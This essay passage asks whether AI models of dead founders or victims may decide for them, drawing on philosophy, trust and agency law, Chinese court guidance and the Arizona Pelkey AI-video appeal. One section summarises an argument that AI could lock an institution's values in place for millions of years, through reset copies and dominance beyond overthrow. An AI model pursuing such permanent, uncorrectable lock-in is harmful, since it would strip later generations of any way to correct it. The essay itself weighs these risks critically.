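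Directors would also have to decide which changes to include. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists several reasons why people's values change: aging, social pressure, physical conditions such as hunger, and new information or arguments. All of these would have shaped the founder had he lived, but directors might want the model to reflect only some of them. They might want it to respond to new arguments as he would have. Few would want it to become more fearful because he would have been ill by now, or to adopt the opinions of friends he would have made.

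### The lock-in argument

Finnveden and colleagues ask how far somebody could go in preventing such changes. They argue that advanced AI would make it possible to hold an institution's values fixed for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Among the values that they think an institution could preserve is doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. Their argument has roughly five premises:

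1. AI systems exist that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.
2. The institution can store its values in detail and copy them without loss.
3. Engineers can build AI systems that reliably pursue those values.
4. The institution can prevent or correct any shift in the systems' values as they learn.
5. The institution is so dominant, militarily and economically, that nobody can overthrow it.

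The conclusion concerns whether this is feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it. Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments for accurate storage and for protection against outside disruption are solid, but they are less certain about the third and fourth premises because they can't rule out every source of change.

Accurate copying is the easiest part to accept. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. Taking the majority of three copies gives the wrong digit about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies this falls to about 0.001%. Practical methods are much more efficient, and spreading the data across the world protects it from local disasters.

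Accurate copying is useful only if the institution has stored the right thing. Finnveden and colleagues point out that writing preserves too little of how a person thinks. For example, nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about moral dilemmas created by new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing minds, which could consider a new dilemma and judge it.

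One way to do this is whole-brain emulation, which would copy a brain's structure in enough detail to run it as software. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Given the question about the council's news site, an emulation of the newspaper publisher would choose between informing townspeople and staying independent of the council by the same process she would have used, even though she never wrote that process down.

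Without emulation, the institution could store an AI system that had learned its founders' values. Finnveden and colleagues imagine the system discussing difficult cases with the founders at length and keeping a huge amount of data about them to predict their views. This is a person model with very good evidence, but the founders have to be alive for the discussions. For people like Matsushita and the publisher, the institution would have only the record, and even a perfect copy would lack whatever the record left out. If the model gives independence less weight than the publisher did, error correction will preserve that mistake for a million years.

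Humans want things for themselves, so two emulations of a founder might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict. An emulation might also change its mind for any of the reasons people ordinarily do. Resetting and testing it repeatedly could seriously wrong it if it is conscious, and Finnveden and colleagues raise the same worry about other AI systems.

They suggest handling new dilemmas by starting a fresh copy of the stored mind for each important decision, so that nothing it learned on earlier occasions can have changed its values. The copy still needs a briefing, so to reduce the influence of any one briefing, the institution would start several copies, give each the evidence and arguments in a different order, and let them discuss the case. This should remove some effects of how the case is presented, but it won't remove an error that all the copies share, just as asking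 any person model the same question repeatedly won't.

It is harder to tell an unwanted shift in values from a proper response to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues propose three warning signs:

- The informed copy's wishes plainly contradict values that the original had stated clearly.
- A less informed copy, after hearing a fair summary of the informed copy's view, is sure that it breaks a rule the original never wanted broken.
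- The verdict depends on something that the copies themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.

Changes of mind that people later endorse could also set off these warnings. A copy of Madison from 1791 would probably have said that he broke the Constitution when he signed the bank bill as president in 1816, and an institution that followed this test would have reset the later Madison. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can suppress changes that come from reflection and learning, as well as changes that nearly everyone would want to avoid.

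The concepts a founder used to state a goal can also become unclear. The publisher's trust exists "to support local newspapers". In a thousand years it may be unclear what counts as a newspaper, and even a perfectly preserved instruction would no longer determine what to do. An institution that feared such cases could refuse to consider troubling arguments, or stop philosophical and technological change. Finnveden and colleagues note that even incoherent values could stay stable in this way. But the institution would then be avoiding the new questions that people wanted the founder's judgment on.

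Another objection is that careful reflection might make very different values converge, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, if so, institutions could keep their different values only by declining to investigate some philosophical questions. On the third premise, they admit that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue chosen goals. Their argument requires a solution only for systems of about human ability, and they expect that enough time and effort would produce one.

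The historical evidence is mixed on whether preserving a founder would preserve an institution. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that changes of leader were by far the largest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. They also cite Anders Sandberg's estimate that without aging, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Coups, wars and revolts remove many rulers before age does, so the argument that preserving a founder would preserve an institution has to assume that the institution is overwhelmingly dominant.

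That premise also makes the proposal dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues warn that an institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future. They think some stability could be good, for example to protect basic rights, and suggest an institution that can change only through approved routes such as voting or moral reflection. Courts can redirect a private trust when its purpose fails, but no court would have power over an institution that nobody could overthrow, so later generations could change its values only if its founders had left them a way.

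## Whether an accurate prediction gives authority to decide

Suppose the newspaper publisher's model never makes a mistake about her. The trustees ask whether the publisher of June 2004, after reading their four-page briefing, would have funded the council's news site, and the model correctly reports that she would have refused. The site's application is still on the table. For her refusal to settle the matter, the trustees need an argument with about four premises:

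1. The prediction is correct.
2. The choice was hers to make.
3. Her right to make it survived her death.
4. A correct prediction may exercise that right for her.

If all four are true, the trustees should turn the site down. Better engineering can help only with the first. Even then, "correct" means correct for the date and briefing the trustees picked, so they remain responsible for both.

### Whose choice it was

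The second premise is most plausible for a patient. A competent adult may refuse treatment even if her doctors think she is being foolish, because it is her body. The premise is also plausible for a woman deciding who should get her savings.

The publisher's claim is weaker. When she signed the deed, she gave the money away, and unless she reserved some power for herself, she also gave the trustees the job of choosing between applicants. If she had come to a meeting in 2008 and spoken against a grant, they could still have approved it, and it would be odd for her objection to become binding after her death.

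A model can't have more authority than the person would have had if present. A founder who owned most of a company's shares could have blocked its sale, but after his death his heirs own those shares. Letting his model decide instead of them would require the third premise.

### Whether anyone can harm the dead

One could defend that premise by showing that dead people still have something at stake. Suppose a rival newspaper falsely reports in 2026 that the publisher took bribes. Many people would feel that the story wrongs her, as well as upsetting her children. The ancient philosopher Epicurus gave the classic objection that a dead person no longer exists to suffer anything.

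Ernest Partridge defended a modern version of this view in 1981. He argued that an interest requires somebody who can care how things turn out, and a dead person can't. He still thought we should honor wills and promises to the dead, because living people make plans that extend past their deaths and can rely on those plans only if everyone keeps up the practice.

Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher disagreed, holding that events can harm people who never find out about them. If a colleague had spent years slandering the publisher behind her back while everyone stayed polite to her face, she would have been worse off without feeling any different. She wouldn't find out about slander after her death either, so it's hard to see why death should make the harm impossible.

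Pitcher argued that the victim of the harm is the living person she used to be, and Feinberg adopted this answer in *Harm to Others* (1984). Pitcher denied that this requires a story printed in 2026 to change anything in 2004. Writing while Ronald Reagan was president, he imagined that the world would blow up during the next presidency. It would then already be true that Reagan was the second-to-last president, although the explosion would not have changed anything about him. In the same way, the false story makes it true that the publisher, in 2004, was someone whose good name would not last.

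Joan Callahan replied in 1987 that we don't need this theory. She thought we usually feel bound by a dead person's wish because what they wanted was worth doing or because living people have a claim to it. Her view explains why few people feel any duty to carry out a spiteful bequest, but it explains the slander less well. The slander still seems to wrong the publisher even if she left no family and nobody else loses anything.

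Even if Feinberg and Pitcher are right, the third premise doesn't follow, because having an interest in a decision doesn't give someone the power to make it. A baby has a large interest in who brings it up but no say. Likewise, the living might owe the publisher honesty about her reputation without owing her a vote on grants.

Their account also depends on interests she actually had. She never thought about a council-funded news site, so the trustees cannot frustrate any wish of hers about it. The model's verdict shows only how she would have weighed keeping townspeople informed against independence from government. That weighting may have been a real fact about her, even if she never had to apply it, but frustrating a wish she would have had seems a much smaller wrong than breaking a promise to her, if it is a wrong at all.

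### Margo and her earlier self

An incapacitated patient is still alive, so she has interests, but her past and present interests may conflict. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the best-known example in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student had met a woman he called Margo, who was in her fifties and had Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed mystery novels, although her place in the book seemed to jump at random from day to day. She painted the same picture over and over and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

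Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, her doctors must choose between following the document and treating a contented woman who doesn't remember signing it.

Dworkin thought respecting Margo's autonomy favors following the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. He held that people have a right to run their own lives so that they can live by their own convictions about what matters. Margo can no longer form such convictions, so her earlier ones still have authority. He allowed that we might be unable to deny antibiotics to a happy patient, but insisted that treating her would go against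 her autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objected in 1995 that many people take life as it comes, with no overall plan. Margo may have pictured years of misery when she signed the document. A patient who refuses treatment today can hear her doctor's arguments and change her mind, but Margo can no longer reconsider. Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia breaks the psychological links that make someone the same person over time, in which case the document would let one person order the death of another.

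An accurate model of the earlier Margo could help settle part of the dispute. Her doctors could tell the model about the novels, the painting and the sandwiches, and ask whether she would still refuse treatment. If she would have revoked the document knowing about them, most of the dispute would disappear. If she would have stood by it, Dworkin and Dresser would still disagree, because Dresser's main concern is for the present Margo, who would die.

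Predictions can also be about what a person will want later. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* discusses Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refused a transplant and insisted that she wouldn't change her mind. The real patient behind the case did change her mind, had the operation, and said at 18 that she was glad. The paper argues that knowing this in advance would have given doctors a reason to oppose her refusal. But they could not have claimed to be deciding as Hannah would, as a surrogate does for an adult, because she had no earlier competent self whose wishes they could follow. A prediction can therefore support a decision without giving it the authority of the person's own choice.

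The publisher has no later self whom her model could hurt, so Dresser's strongest objection doesn't apply to her. The townspeople would have to live with the verdict. Dworkin's argument gives her model only limited support, because he was defending a decision that Margo had made and signed in his example.

### What a choice does that a prediction can't

Dworkin himself gave one of the best arguments against the fourth premise, in a 1973 essay on John Rawls. Suppose that on Monday a man doesn't know his painting is valuable and would sell it for $100 if anyone asked. Nobody asks, and on Tuesday he learns its worth. A buyer can't sue on Wednesday to get the painting for $100, even if he can prove that the man would have accepted that price on Monday. Dworkin concluded that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

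Other choices work the same way. A man's oldest friend may know for certain that he would accept a marriage proposal, but she can't accept it for him. Even if her predictions are never wrong, they don't commit him to anything, and he is free to choose otherwise until he says yes himself. Saying yes changes what he and his partner owe each other, and he then has to answer for his choice.

Emergency medicine is the best case for the fourth premise. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger because nearly anyone in that state would agree. But this permission covers only treatment that can't wait, and it ends when the patient wakes up and can speak. The prediction that the patient would agree helps justify the operation, but the surgeon, not the patient, makes the decision and is responsible for it.

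Even a perfect model that worked through the publisher's reasons just as she would have would not have her authority to decide. It might be making choices rather than only forecasting hers, but it would be a second decision-maker who happened to agree with her. Similarly, an identical twin who always reached the same conclusions as his brother still couldn't sign his brother's checks.

### Why an agent's authority ends at death

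In law, an agent is someone authorized to act for another person, the principal, for example by selling a house under a power of attorney. The agent's acts bind the principal. This authority ordinarily ends when the principal dies.

The rule can override even clear instructions. In 1820 Lewis Rousmaniere borrowed money from a man named Hunt and, as security, gave him a power of attorney to sell his shares in two ships. Rousmaniere died insolvent a few months later. Hunt had Rousmaniere's wishes in writing, but in *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823) the US Supreme Court held that his power to sell had ended with the death. The power would have survived if Hunt had held a legal interest in the ships themselves, because he would then have been acting in his own right.

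The rule makes sense because a living principal can watch the agent, correct a misunderstanding and withdraw the power, and she bears the losses if the agent does badly. After she dies, nobody is in that position, and the property belongs to people who never chose the agent.

Legislatures have relaxed the rule for incapacity. American states now let people sign a power of attorney that continues after they lose the ability to decide, so that someone can pay their bills and protect their interests. These powers also end at death, when an executor takes over with authority from the will and the court and with duties to creditors and heirs. A company that wants a founder's model to keep acting in his name after his death wants it to have authority that even a human agent he chose and trusted would lose.

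### What consent could add

If the publisher had agreed in writing to the model, her consent would answer the complaint that others were using her letters and name without asking. It would also give the trustees a better reason to consider the model's predictions, since she would have wanted them to.

How much a person's consent permits depends on its terms. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish agreeing to a reconstruction, agreeing to a particular task, and agreeing to serve indefinitely. In their study of the Zhang Xuefeng models, some people posted warnings about videos in which an AI version of him predicted essay topics for the national exam. Even if Zhang had agreed to let a model give admissions advice, that permission would not have covered these predictions. Daniel Dennett's consent to DigiDan limited who could use it and how long it would last.

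The publisher might go further and agree in advance to whatever the model decides, much as people do when they accept arbitration. Two companies promise to obey an arbitrator's ruling before they know what it will be, and courts hold them to it. This is probably the best argument that consent can support the fourth premise. But both sides in an arbitration have agreed to it, and the townspeople never agreed to anything. The publisher also can't give the model a power that she had already given to her trustees.

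Consent given before death can't replace the ability to say no later. A living adviser can decline a question, withdraw earlier advice or stop altogether. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a reusable model removes the natural stopping point, since others can keep assigning it work after the person dies. An accurate model would sometimes predict that the person would have refused to answer or would have tired of being consulted, but few companies would want to pay for a model that does this. A sensible consent would therefore name the permitted subjects, expire after a few years unless somebody renews it, and give a named person the right to switch the model off.

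When a person left no consent, people tend to guess whether they would have agreed. One commenter in the same study argued that a free tool helping more families would fit Zhang's commitments, and another challenged people who assumed he would have agreed. Asking the model doesn't help, because even an accurate yes would be hypothetical consent, which is no more binding than Monday's price for the painting.

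### Who may object in China

Relatives are the obvious people to object once the person can't. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court gave them a legal way to do so. Its *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) contains 24 articles of guidance for judges on disputes involving AI, and article 4 covers what it calls "AI resurrection of the dead".

Under the article, someone who uses AI to make and then use or publish a recognizable digital figure of a living person without permission infringes that person's rights, unless the law provides otherwise. The same applies to training a system on someone's voice to imitate it. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that a Beijing court had already ruled this way in a voice case in April 2024.

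Under the article, close relatives can sue over an unauthorized digital figure of a dead person if making or using it infringes the person's name, likeness or reputation. They sue under article 994 of the Civil Code, which gives the claim first to the spouse, children and parents. The guidance leaves some hard cases open. For example, if a company built a respectful and accurate model of its dead founder without asking his children, a judge would have to decide whether that alone infringes his name or likeness.

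The guidance also bases liability on fault, unless a statute sets a stricter rule. Judges should consider how autonomous the system was, what its developer did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control the result. A company that provides a generative AI service is liable for infringing content if it fails to act promptly after a proper notice. A user who deliberately prompts the system to produce such content is also liable.

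None of this gives relatives the power to decide what the dead person would have wanted. They can sue over the use of his identity, but they can't make a board obey him. Shi and DiFranzo observe that such claims protect the person represented, and that a family that took bad advice from the model has a different complaint.

### A model as evidence: the Pelkey video

The least demanding way to use a model is as evidence. Someone who already has the authority to decide considers the model's answer along with the other evidence, and the other side can challenge it. An Arizona court has considered how this use can go wrong.

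Ten people spoke in support of Christopher Pelkey at the 2025 sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas, who had shot him, and an AI video of Pelkey came last, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*. The video began by explaining that it was an AI recreation. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to find words for her own statement, so she wrote a script for him instead, the Copper Courier reported. The avatar offered forgiveness and called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

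Judge Todd Lang said the forgiveness felt genuine. He noted that the family had demanded the maximum sentence but had let Pelkey "speak from his heart", as they saw it, and added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." He then imposed the maximum sentence for manslaughter, 10.5 years. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) says prosecutors had asked for nine years, while the ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* says the sentence was one year longer than they had requested.

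On appeal, Horcasitas argued that the lifelike recreation made imagined statements seem authentic and gave them undue emotional weight. The state and the victims replied that the video was plainly the sister's work and no different from other videos at such hearings, as Mealey's reported in *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). They also said it portrayed Pelkey's character accurately.

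The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction on 30 September 2026 but threw out the sentence and ordered a new one. The lawyer Evan Brown explains the reasoning in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (2026). The court accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented his sister's imagined statements as coming directly from him. Telling viewers that AI had made it didn't fix this. The judges described Pelkey's thoughts in the video as "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister", in an opinion quoted in CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Horcasitas had not objected at the sentencing, so he had to meet the demanding standard of fundamental error, and the court found that he had.

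The court couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence. The message favored Horcasitas on its face, yet he got the maximum. Perhaps a likable and forgiving victim makes a killing seem worse, even as he asks for mercy. If so, the video may have pushed the judge toward a harsher sentence, and no test of whether its words matched Pelkey's opinions would have detected this.

Wales may well have been right about her brother. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) quotes her as saying after the ruling, "Chris' sentiment does not change." A perfect model might have met the objection about reliability, but Pelkey would still never have spoken the words. Wales could have told the judge in her own voice that she thought her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, and the judge could have asked how she knew. Even if Pelkey had survived and told the court he forgave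 the man who shot him, the judge would still have had to decide the punishment.

A party who offers a model as evidence should have to explain who built it and from what, and the builder should be available for questioning. The judge is responsible for relying on the model, and if that was a mistake, an appeal can correct it. For Horcasitas, the correction did not come until seventeen months after the sentencing, and Pelkey's family now faces another hearing.

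### A model as adviser

Advice goes further because trustees or directors deliberately seek the model's opinion. They may value it because the publisher's views help them understand the purpose she chose for the trust, and because she knew a great deal about running local newspapers.

The second reason rests on her expertise, not her rights, and an accurate model of an expert reproduces the expert's errors. A flawless model of a leading physician from 1820 would reproduce the advice to bleed patients. The publisher's predicted refusal rests partly on her bad forecast about internet news. The trustees should ask for her reasons as well as her verdict, and ignore any reason that has turned out to be false.

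The trustees are responsible for a grant they make based on the model's output, much as they would be if they had followed a bad accountant's advice. They may have a claim against the builder if he misdescribed the model or built it carelessly. Sellers will try to avoid such claims. One seller of access to a Zhang model promised parents individual consultations with him, then stated in the same advertisement that the service covered only installation. Trustees who accept terms like that should assume they carry the whole risk.

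### A model that decides

The model's answer is binding only if all four premises hold, or if a legal document makes it binding whether or not it is accurate. The case for letting the model decide is strongest where the choice was plainly the person's own and a mistake would do little harm, such as the choice of music for her funeral. Even then, her daughter might reasonably overrule the model if the organist can't play the piece.

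For anything larger, the problem of errors gets worse as the model improves. A perfect model makes no mistakes about the publisher, so the only mistakes left are her own. If she had made a bad grant while she was alive, people could have criticized her, and she could have done better the next year. When her model makes the same bad grant, its builder can truthfully say that the model worked as intended, the trustees can say that they had no choice, and she is no longer alive to respond to criticism or correct the mistake.

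A legislature could require a living person to sign each decision and answer for it. This would be fair only if the law let that person read the model's reasons and refuse to sign. The signer would then be making the decision, and the model's output would again be advice.
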